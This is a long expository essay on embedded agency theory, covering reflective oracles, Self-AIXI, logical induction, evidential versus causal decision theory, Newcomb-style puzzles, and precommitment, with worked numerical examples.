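In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a large set of strategies, and proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their convergence result applies to players who don't know the game and explore by Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Leike, Taylor, Wyeth and Hutter, solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected reward. According to this later paper, the 2016 work did not fully state or prove such a solution. The later paper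 also extends the method to more than two symbols.

Its policy class contains every policy that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out, including all computable policies. The class also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy in the class, so an agent can use a member of the class as its self-model.

Two of the theorems apply this to Self-AIXI. In Theorem 30, only the policies use the oracle, and an ordinary program can compute the environment mixture to any precision. Under these conditions, the class contains a Self-AIXI policy. But no procedure can list all the computable environments without also listing programs that fail to define one, so the theorem doesn't cover a mixture over all of them.

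Theorem 31 removes this limit by giving the environments the same oracle. The environment class then includes every computable environment and environments containing other agents that use the oracle. The Self-AIXI policy still belongs to its own policy class. If the oracle is limit-computable, every environment and policy in the two classes is too.

These theorems provide the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues had assumed, but not the off-policy condition in the 2023 proof. An agent can therefore be among its own hypotheses and still never start a good investment.

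### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead treats the agent and its surroundings as one program, called a universe, which produces actions and observations in turn. The agent predicts both with a single mixture over universes, so its own actions can change its beliefs about the rest of the world.

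To get a grain of truth, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture over programs that can consult an oracle about the mixture itself. They can ask, for example, whether it gives the next bit a probability above 0.7. The paper proves that such a mixture exists, though there may be more than one for the same starting weights. It also shows how to build similar agents with an ordinary reflective oracle, and compares the two methods:

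| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Any program that uses the oracle | One shared mixture |
| Programs that never produce an output | The oracle fills in their missing probability | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Starting weights | Can differ between agents | The same for all agents |
| Questions per output bit | No limit | A limit that the program sets before asking |
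| Planning | Over an infinite future | A finite number of steps, approximately |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's method because a program that runs forever without output cannot affect the forecast. With a reflective oracle, such a program with a weight of 1/1000 could shift a forecast by up to about 0.001, in a direction unrelated to the evidence. The predictions converge in either case.

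An agent using the inductor can't compare values exactly, because that could take infinitely many questions and the number it can ask is limited. It compares them to within a small error, and over time it can reduce the error and plan further ahead. The paper proves that such an agent and an environment that obeys the same limits together form a universe that is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Learning part of a pattern

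Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* why a stronger ordinary oracle would not be enough. If the hypotheses can use a halting oracle, the best predictor for this larger set needs a stronger oracle, and the same happens at every level. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because the best predictor is itself one of the hypotheses.

The predictor can therefore use its own forecasts to build new hypotheses. Kusum considers rules that cover only some of the bits in a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the one before it". She constructs a hypothesis that follows this rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. This hypothesis is in the set, so it can never outperform the predictor by more than a fixed amount. The predictor therefore has to learn the rule, whatever the odd bits are.

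In particular, the predictor learns the environment in which rewards copy actions, even if the actions follow no computable pattern. Kusum also proves this for rules that give only probabilities or ranges of probabilities. If the description of a rule and the fixed overhead total 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most 100 × ln 2 / (2 × 0.1²), or about 3,466, however long the sequence is.

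This suggests that a joint predictor could learn how its environment responds even if it could not predict its own actions. An agent that chooses by one-step lookahead would still need good forecasts of its later actions to evaluate its options.

### What a real agent does not inherit

Wyeth and Hutter see the limit-computable oracle as a practical advantage because it gives the reflective version of AIXI an anytime algorithm, which designers can stop at any moment to use its current guess. But the agent is still computationally unbounded, which they call a serious limitation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement.

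Stopping early can also undo the consistency that makes the oracle useful. For example, after an hour of computing, the current guess might be that the oracle always answers yes to the self-defeating program. The program would then always output 0, and the forecast would be wrong.

The commenter on Dewey's post saw a deeper problem, which is that an agent with a reflective oracle can learn the action probabilities of a much smarter agent by asking the oracle a few questions. This leaves out the hard part of the bounded problem, explaining how a small computation can predict a large one. In the earlier example, a millisecond of computation would have to predict the result of 17 minutes of computation. Another commenter suggested that Vadim Kosoy's "optimal predictors" might play the same role for bounded agents, but described both reflective oracles and optimal predictors as tools for analysis,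 not algorithms.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, practical approximations such as neural networks will probably lack a grain of truth. It is not known whether their predictions would then get only slightly worse or fail badly. A trained network does avoid the endless chain of copies, because it returns a forecast without simulating any agent. More reasoning can improve that forecast by adding computation, but it adds no observations.

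The proofs also require all the agents to share one oracle. The paper describes this as a kind of consistency computed in advance, which separately built agents would not have. Sharing is easier to justify for a single agent that models itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* adds that the convergence results should hold even if the real environment uses no oracle.

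### Logical induction

Logical induction is the best-known attempt to give a computable reasoner sensible beliefs about computations it can't finish, including its own later ones. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. For example, it can give a probability to "this program will output 'left'" even if the program would take a century to run.

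The method treats probabilities as market prices. A sentence with probability 0.7 is like a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Traders are efficient programs that buy and sell these tickets. The inductor has to set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could find, some trader would profit from it forever.

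This condition leads to a form of self-trust. Once the inductor has been running long enough, its present probability for a sentence, conditional on its giving that sentence a probability above 0.8 next year, is about 0.8 or more. An agent that acts only on proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to trust its later self in this way.

Each day's probabilities can be computed in finite time, so the method needs no oracle. But the published algorithm finds them by brute-force search, which is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees also apply only in the limit and don't specify how soon the agent will get close to it.

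Some of these results are weak even in the limit. Kusum notes that one of Garrabrant and colleagues' results about average forecasting error only makes zero a limit point, so the error keeps returning close to zero but may move away in between. An inductor could have an average error below 0.01 on day 1,000, 0.2 for most of the next million days, and then below 0.001, and still satisfy the theorem if the pattern continued. A stronger result makes the error converge to zero, but it requires feedback about the outcomes.

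A self-predicting agent gets this feedback immediately for its next action. It never gets feedback on its beliefs about situations it never reaches, such as the investor's forecast of what it would do after a first investment. For those beliefs, it would have to reason from its own program, and the calculation it needs to predict may be far larger than any it can run.

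## Deciding whether the agent's own action counts as evidence

An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn about the world from what it does. Suppose a thousand robots run the same program, and one of them is about to skip a safety check. The others have probably decided the same way, so the robot's choice is evidence about what they decided, even though it has no influence on them. When the robot compares skipping with checking, it can use this evidence or ignore it, and the two methods can lead to different actions.

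### Two ways to value an action

Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcome the agent should expect given that it takes the action. Causal decision theory values it by the outcome to expect if something outside the agent had set the action, leaving unchanged everything the action can't influence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both theories with a hidden state s, an unobserved fact that may affect both the action a and the outcome e:

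Evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The label "do" marks an outside intervention. The formulas differ only in whether the action changes the probability of the hidden state.

In one example, half the population carries a parasite that costs its host 10 points and attracts the host to cats. Carriers pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 point and does not cause infection. By Bayes' rule, someone who pets the kitten is a carrier with probability 0.8, so the evidential value of petting is 1 − 8 = −7, compared with −2 for leaving the kitten alone. The causal calculation keeps the probability of infection at 0.5 either way and gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. The evidential agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection, even though petting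 is harmless.

### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the evidential agent does better. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and neither can see the other's choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The copy runs the same program in the same situation, so it makes the same choice. An evidential agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal agent assigns the copy the same probability q of cooperating whichever action it takes itself. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

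Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even if the other agent isn't an exact copy. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability m, the evidential values are 2m for cooperating and 3 − 2m for defecting, so cooperating is better when m is above 0.75.

A defender of causal theory can say that the agent cannot affect its twin's choice, and that defecting earns one more point in either case. The evidentialist can answer that the agent cannot get the 3 points, because a copy that reasons the same way will defect too. The question is easier for a designer who writes one program for both machines, because the program causes both actions, and a program that cooperates earns more than one that defects.

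### Sequences of actions

When an agent acts repeatedly, its past actions are evidence about the hidden state under both theories. Everitt and colleagues show that the theories differ only over the action the agent is considering now. With μ for the agent's model, the probability of the next observation e is:

Action-evidential: Σₛ μ(s | ha) · μ(e | s, ha)

Causal: Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, ha)

Evidential theory has a second extension, called policy-evidential, in which the agent treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal theory has only one extension, because an intervention on a later action gives no information about earlier events.

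The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a longer version of the parasite example. The agent can first pay a doctor 4 points to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten, which it plans not to pet. The action-evidential agent values not paying at −4.3, so it pays. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it values not paying at −3.5 and doesn't pay.

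An agent with one-step lookahead chooses only its next action, so the action-evidential theory suits it better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts this theory too, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

### Where the choice enters Self-AIXI's formula

Catt and colleagues' formula for Self-AIXI weights each candidate policy by ω(π | h), which depends only on the history before the action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that this would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". It argues that Catt and colleagues probably did not intend this, because the formula is inconsistent with the rest of their paper. The definition in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* instead uses the updated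 weights, ω(π | ha), so the agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy.

Counting its own action as evidence can change whether the delivery robot sweeps for 1 point or walks to the bay on its first shift. Suppose the loader, the candidate policy that usually loads parcels, walks to the bay with probability 0.9, and the idler does so with probability 0.1.

| Weights used | Weight of the loader | Chance of loading | Value of walking | Choice |
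|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action, ω(π \| h) | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.8 | sweep |
| After the action, ω(π \| ha) | 0.5625 | 0.55 | 2.2 | walk |

With the updated weights, the robot reasons that if it walks, it is probably the kind of robot that loads. This happens to be right, since the robot would always load at the bay. But if the idler were the one that usually walked, the update would mislead the robot by lowering the value of walking to 0.45. The update also has no effect on the investor that never starts a good investment, if its candidate policies are all equally likely to make the first investment by accident.

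Even with the updated weights, Self-AIXI gets no evidence about the environment from its own action, because it keeps its beliefs about the environment separate from its beliefs about its own behaviour. It can therefore cooperate with a twin only if, in one of its environment models, the twin's action depends on Self-AIXI's.

### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation, because its agents predict themselves and their surroundings with a single mixture. The paper analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent gives a starting weight α to the hypothesis that the other agent is an identical copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other agent's policy is drawn independently from the same set of policies. With the payoffs above, the value of cooperating minus the value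 of defecting is 2w − 1, where w is the current weight of the copy hypothesis, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds one half.

Suppose α = 0.2. Both agents defect at first, and every matching action is evidence that they are copies. With illustrative chances that an independent policy would have defected in every round so far, the weights develop like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance for an independent policy | Weight of the copy hypothesis | Next choice |
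|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate forever. But if policies that always defect against a defector made up 30% of the weight, the chance used in the third column would never fall below 0.3, the probability of the copy hypothesis would never rise above 0.45, and the agents would defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the starting weights, and the paper argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

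The paper calls the resulting state a subjective embedded equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, with its action counted as evidence.
- Each agent's predictions about what actually happens are correct.

The second condition does not cover actions that the agents never take. If both twins always cooperate, nothing tests their beliefs about what would follow a defection. The paper defines those beliefs by assigning probability ε to both twins defecting and 1 − ε to both cooperating, then letting ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, a defection by one twin implies a defection by the other, and this remains true in the limit. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each player assumes that the others' policies stay fixed if it changes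 its own.

The main theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see each other's past actions. If each agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in, and each agent gives every action a positive probability, the agents eventually come within any chosen margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to a stricter equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same rule to work out what would follow from a change of action.

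These theorems do not guarantee cooperation, since permanent defection can also meet both conditions. They assume full planning, and the corresponding theorem for an agent with one-step lookahead again requires the off-policy condition that can fail for Self-AIXI.

### Which kind of agent Hibbard's is

Hibbard's agent selects a single program before it considers any action, and the program takes actions as inputs. Considering an action therefore can't change which program the agent believes, although his formula looks evidential because it conditions the probability of the next recorded value on the history and the action. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal and action-evidential choices agree when there is only one possible hidden state, and a single program chosen in advance is effectively such a case.

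The difference between causal and evidential agents depends on what the program has learned. Everitt and colleagues note that a modeller can rewrite any model with several hidden states as a model with one hidden state, without changing the probability of any action or observation. A causal agent that uses the rewritten model makes the same choices as an evidential one. Hibbard's search can produce a similar result, because it rewards a program for predicting values from actions, whether or not the actions caused those values.

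For example, suppose a robot's bearings are worn on 20% of days. During training, a supervisor hears the worn bearings grinding and orders maintenance on 90% of those days, and on 10% of the others. The robot has no microphone. Its record shows that days with maintenance went badly:

| | With maintenance | Without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Value on days with worn bearings | 5 | 0 |
| Value on other days | 7 | 8 |
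| Average in the training record | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Average if the robot did the same every day | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The robot learns to skip maintenance, although daily maintenance would be slightly better. Experience later lowers the value it assigns to skipping to 6.4, but this is still above 5.6, so it never corrects the mistake.

This problem disappears if the history contains everything that influenced the past actions. If the robot had recorded the grinding, it could compare 5 with maintenance to 0 without it on noisy days, and 7 to 8 on quiet ones. It would then get maintenance only when needed and average 7.4. Philosophers make a related point about the kitten, called the tickle defence. Someone who already knows how strongly they want to pet the kitten learns nothing more about the parasite by petting it.

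An agent that computes its actions from its recorded history meets this condition for its own choices, as long as nothing else interferes with its processor or actuators. Actions that others choose for it during training may not. Designers can record the reasons for those actions or, as Hibbard plans for the second stage of training, force some random choices. If maintenance were chosen at random, it would be equally common on noisy and quiet days, so the recorded averages would be correct, at 6.6 and 6.4.

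Even with a complete history, twins' actions remain connected because they share a program. What Hibbard's agent learned about its twin would depend on how the two had chosen in the past. If both had acted on their own calculations, their choices would always have matched, and the record would show an average payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If designers had made them choose by independent coin tosses, the averages would be 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The randomisation that corrects the maintenance record would therefore lead the twins to defect.

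*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a similar example with an agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. The agent can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself if it believes that its environment copies its actions. It then acts like an evidential agent, but it does so because it is wrong about what its actions cause.

### Whether an agent can predict the choice it is making

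An agent can treat its present action as evidence only if it has a probability for each action it might take. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent can't have such probabilities, a thesis usually called "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument is that the odds an agent accepts, a common measure of belief, don't measure its beliefs about its own actions. Suppose an agent is choosing between an option worth 5 and one worth 3, and someone offers it a free ticket that pays 4 if it takes the lesser option. The agent accepts the ticket and takes that option, for a total of 7. It does so because 7 is more than 5, however unlikely it thought the option was beforehand.

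Levi also argued that an agent confident in its own rationality has nothing left to decide once it knows which option is best. If it is certain that it will choose that option, it gives the others a probability of zero, so they are no longer options for it.

In 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments and the claim that such probabilities would be useless for choosing. He concluded that an agent can deliberate and still predict its own choice. James Joyce replied in the same year that beliefs about one's present action are unusual because the decision itself makes them true. An agent can therefore hold and revise them without earlier evidence, but they are still beliefs. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek reviewed and rejected the main arguments that deliberation rules out self-prediction.

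The bet is a weak objection for agents like Self-AIXI, because designers can read the probabilities directly from the self-model. The causal version of Self-AIXI doesn't use the probability of its present action when it chooses, but it needs that probability immediately afterwards to update its weights. The evidential version needs these probabilities while choosing.

Levi's point about certainty is a more serious problem for the evidential formulas, because P(e | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action a nonzero probability, even though the agent's real policy is deterministic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the corresponding condition a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can meet it by including a hypothesis that it acts completely at random.

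### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about one's own action also causes trouble for an agent that reasons with proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, an agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program and the program of its simple world, which pays out whichever note it takes. The agent searches until it finds a single proof of what both actions would pay, then takes the action with the higher payoff.

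The agent may find a proof of this sentence, S: "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the agent finds it first.
2. The agent's program then makes it take the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, an if-statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
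5. The agent's theory can follow these steps, so it proves "if S has a proof, S is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five. Everything it has proved is true, but only because it never takes the ten. The investor that never invests has a similar problem, because it never tests its belief about what would happen if it did.

One repair is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will not take the ten, and take the ten if it finds one. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe". The world's program gives an easy proof that taking the ten pays 10. Combining this with a proof that taking the ten pays 0 would give a slightly longer proof that the agent doesn't take the ten. If the first search were long enough to find that longer proof, the agent would take the ten, and its theory would have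 proved something false. So if the theory proves only truths and the first search is long enough, the agent can't find a proof that taking the ten pays 0. The repair depends on that first search being long enough, and it doesn't show how to compare actions in more complicated worlds.

A second repair is to have the agent take every action at random with a small probability, so that it can never be certain it won't take the ten. But its evidence about the ten may then come only from accidents. If a fault causes these accidents and also makes the agent drop whatever it is holding, the agent's record will show that taking the ten is worth nothing, although a deliberate choice would have been worth 10. This is the maintenance problem again, and it goes away only if the randomness affects the outcome solely through the action taken.

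Replacing proofs with probabilities also helps only partly. *Embedded Agency* points out that a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own program should know its action too, because the theory assumes it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. More realistic agents don't know all these consequences but may have the same difficulty.

Self-AIXI and Hibbard's agent avoid the logical version because their environment models take an action as an input and calculate its consequences. Neither agent needs to derive those consequences from a proof about whether it will take the action.

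### Being predicted by others

Other agents may also predict a self-predicting agent, sometimes better than it predicts itself. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. An agent that always takes the action with the highest calculated value loses every round to an opponent that can run its program. Hibbard had learning programs play this game by trying to predict each other, and found that more computing resources gave a player an advantage.

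For this reason, the agent in Hibbard's book has an option to act at random, which the 2014 version lacked. Suppose the opponent correctly predicts 80% of the agent's deliberate choices. The agent's record will then show a 20% success rate for choosing heads or tails and 50% for the random option, so the ordinary rule for choosing actions selects the random option. The random source must be private, because the agent becomes predictable again if the opponent can read the source or reproduce its sequence from a known starting number.

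*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that players can also come to randomise without a special action. If they know the game, care little about the future and share a reflective oracle, they eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. But they randomise only when both actions have exactly the same value, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always prevent such ties. The paper replies that its setting does not allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs enough to make the values equal. A real agent has no such oracle, so an explicit random option seems more practical.

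Randomness can help even against a perfect predictor of deliberate choices. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) notes that the man has a chance of escape if he chooses by flipping a fair coin that Death can't predict.

A predictor can gain even more control by talking to the agent. *Embedded Agency* explains that if the predictor knows how the agent will respond to each piece of information, it can choose the agent's action by choosing what to say. A private random source limits this control only when the agent uses it.

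### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because the transparent box always adds $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, it should take only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the million. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

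Hibbard dismisses the problem, but it does not require a perfect predictor, which makes it harder to dismiss. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the predictor as highly accurate but not necessarily perfect. On the evidential argument, if the predictor is wrong with probability ε, taking one box is worth (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. One box is therefore better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that such situations are fairly common, for example when an employer judges whether someone will be trustworthy. A predictor that can read an AI system's source code could be much more accurate than an employer.

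Hibbard's random option would make the agent unpredictable, but that would lower its average payoff in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent known to take one box averages $990,000. The predictor can't foresee the choice of an agent that tosses a private coin. If it then fills the box half the time, that agent averages $500,500. In Robert Nozick's original 1969 version, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise, so the coin-tosser would average only $500.

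Hibbard's agent might take one box anyway. If it had faced the 99% predictor many times and made its own choices, its recorded payoffs would average about $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. If it had instead trained on random choices that the predictor couldn't foresee, they would average about $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, and the agent would take both.

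## Allowing for later choices the agent would not endorse now

A self-model can be accurate and still predict something the agent doesn't want. For example, a person may plan to start saving next month but know from experience that they won't. The agent can ignore the forecast, plan around it, or try to keep it from coming true. Economists and moral philosophers debated these responses long before Self-AIXI, and their positions correspond fairly closely to full planning and one-step lookahead.

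### A plan that tomorrow's agent will break

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that someone who makes the best plan today generally won't follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose an agent counts everything after today at half its value. It can have 4 tomorrow or 6 the day after.

| | Value of the 4 | Value of the 6 | Preferred |
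|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | 2 | 3 | the 6 |
| Judged tomorrow | 4 | 3 | the 4 |

The agent learns nothing new overnight and the rewards stay the same. But tomorrow the reward of 4 is immediate, so the agent stops halving it, which produces a preference reversal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments suggest that people and other animals discount the future in a way that often causes such reversals.

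Strotz also worked out how an agent can avoid them. The relative weight of two future dates must stay the same as they approach, which happens only if the agent discounts at a constant rate. With γ = 0.9, the values are 3.6 and 4.86 today, and 4 and 5.4 tomorrow, so the agent prefers the 6 on both days. The planning equations that Hibbard starts from use the same γ at every step, so they avoid reversals. AIXI's sum of rewards up to a fixed final step avoids them too, because reversals come from weights that depend on how far away a reward is, and AIXI's weights depend only on the date.

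A window that moves with the agent is less safe. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 counts only the rewards of the current day and the next. Today it values tomorrow's reward of 4 at 3.6 and ignores the reward of 6 on the day after, which is outside its window. Tomorrow it will value the 4 at 4 and the 6 at 5.4, so it will prefer to wait. AIQI uses a moving window, so it could change its mind in this way, although the effect is small if the window is long. A change to the agent's utility function can also make its later choices conflict with its present ones.

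### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose the agent that halves future rewards can pay 0.4 today to bind itself to waiting for the 6. Binding is a form of precommitment, an action that removes a later option or makes it more costly. Whether the agent pays depends on how it treats its forecast:

- A naive agent ignores the coming reversal and expects to follow whichever plan looks best today.
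- A sophisticated agent works out what it will prefer later and chooses the best plan it will actually carry out.
- A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best today and keeps to it tomorrow, even though it would then prefer the 4.

| Agent | Value of not binding, as the agent sees it | Pays to bind itself? | Result, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3 | no | takes the 4, worth 2 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | yes | gets the 6, worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 |
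| Resolute | 3 | no | gets the 6, worth 3 |

The standard illustration is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. A naive Ulysses sails toward the island untied, expecting to continue home, and never leaves. A sophisticated Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast.

Strotz thought precommitment was common. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He believed that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from precommitting more often. Suppose the example has a 25% chance that the 6 will fall through after the agent has bound itself. Binding is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.4 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 it can get by staying free and taking the 4.

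### Whether an agent should keep to its plan

The resolute agent does best in the table because it gets the 6 without paying. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, partly in response to the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond had argued that only an agent that maximises expected utility and learns by Bayes' rule can be sure of following any plan that looks best at the start.

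Figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* can illustrate his argument. An agent draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. If the number is 35 or higher, it receives a fixed prize. Otherwise it chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 unless the ticket is number 1. Many people who plan in advance prefer the certain $2,400 if the fixed prize is also $2,400, but prefer the gamble if the fixed prize is $0.

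Once the agent knows that its ticket is below 35, it can no longer receive the fixed prize, so both versions of the game offer it the same choice. If it considers only what can still happen, it will choose the same way in both and break one of its plans. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this because it makes the same plan in both versions.

McClennen and the economist Mark Machina replied that the agent can keep both plans. *Decision Theory* objects that it is hard to see what it means to choose against one's preferences. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, its preferences should already include the value of doing so. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be imagining later steps at which the agent isn't free to choose.

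Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which *Dynamic Choice* describes, is a harder case for both sides. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. By the afternoon they will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain them nothing. Anyone who expects to reason this way can't form the intention, so they don't get paid.

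McClennen and David Gauthier conclude that we should judge ways of deliberating by their results. A person who carries out such plans gets the million and a day of illness, which is better than nothing. Critics reply that drinking the toxin would still be senseless. Michael Bratman's version of resoluteness depends on whether the person would regret abandoning the plan. This supports waiting for the 6, because an agent that took the 4 would probably regret it the next day. It doesn't seem to support drinking the toxin, since nobody who already had the money would regret staying well.

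For a machine, the dispute is partly about when its designers have it maximise value. They can write a program that stores a plan and executes it without comparing values again. Such a program would wait for the 6 and drink the toxin. But it would effectively be precommitted, so it would have the same difficulty with uncertainty. If the 6 became unavailable, it would keep waiting unless its plan covered that case.

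The program also lets today's preferences override tomorrow's, and it isn't obvious why they should. Strotz compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals" with conflicting interests. He would trust people to bind themselves only if they did so a couple of years ahead, when no option is close enough to tempt them.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers ask a similar question about what a person ought to do. In the standard example, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The worst is that he accepts and writes nothing. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he probably won't write it. Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and its best-known treatment is Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and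 actualism* (1986).

Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If he has a 0.3 chance of writing after he accepts, accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 5 from declining. Actualists hold that he ought to decline because of what he would be likely to do if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

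The best argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice would probably lead to the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives Christopher Woodard's example of someone afraid of flying. If they know they won't board the plane, it seems foolish to buy a ticket just because they could board. Possibilists can reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a further duty to decline if he isn't going to write.

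Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape a duty because they would neglect it. Under actualism, the professor has no duty to help the student, and the only reason is that he is unreliable. In a more extreme case from the same entry, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Simple forms of actualism imply that he ought to kill the one.

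I find it hard to accept either verdict in full, and several philosophers have looked for a position in between.

Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism accepts two duties that the professor cannot fulfil together. He ought to decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if the choice is between whole courses of action. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still avoid doing wrong. He has a duty to decline only because he wouldn't write the review after accepting, so if he did accept and write it, he would never have had that duty. This reply is weaker when the forecast is a probability, because writing the review doesn't show that his chance of writing it was higher than 0.3.

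Under securitism, which Douglas Portmore defends, the professor ought to accept and firmly decide to write the review if deciding today would get it written, and to decline if no decision today would. Critics object that this still excuses people whose character is so bad that none of their good decisions last. On Michael McKinsey's view, the professor's first duty is to accept and write the review. If he won't do that, his second duty is to decline. *Probabilism* offers another intermediate view, for agents whose future choices are still open.

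### How the formal agents would choose

An agent that uses full planning assumes it will later take the best action, so it values accepting at 10 and accepts, as a possibilist would. An agent that uses one-step lookahead with an accurate self-model predicts what it will actually do later, so it values accepting at 3 and declines, as an actualist would.

The match with possibilism is imperfect, because a possibilist can admit that the professor probably won't write the review and still say that he ought to accept. A full planner has no separate forecast of its behaviour. It accepts because it assumes, when calculating, that it will write the review, which makes it more like the naive agent.

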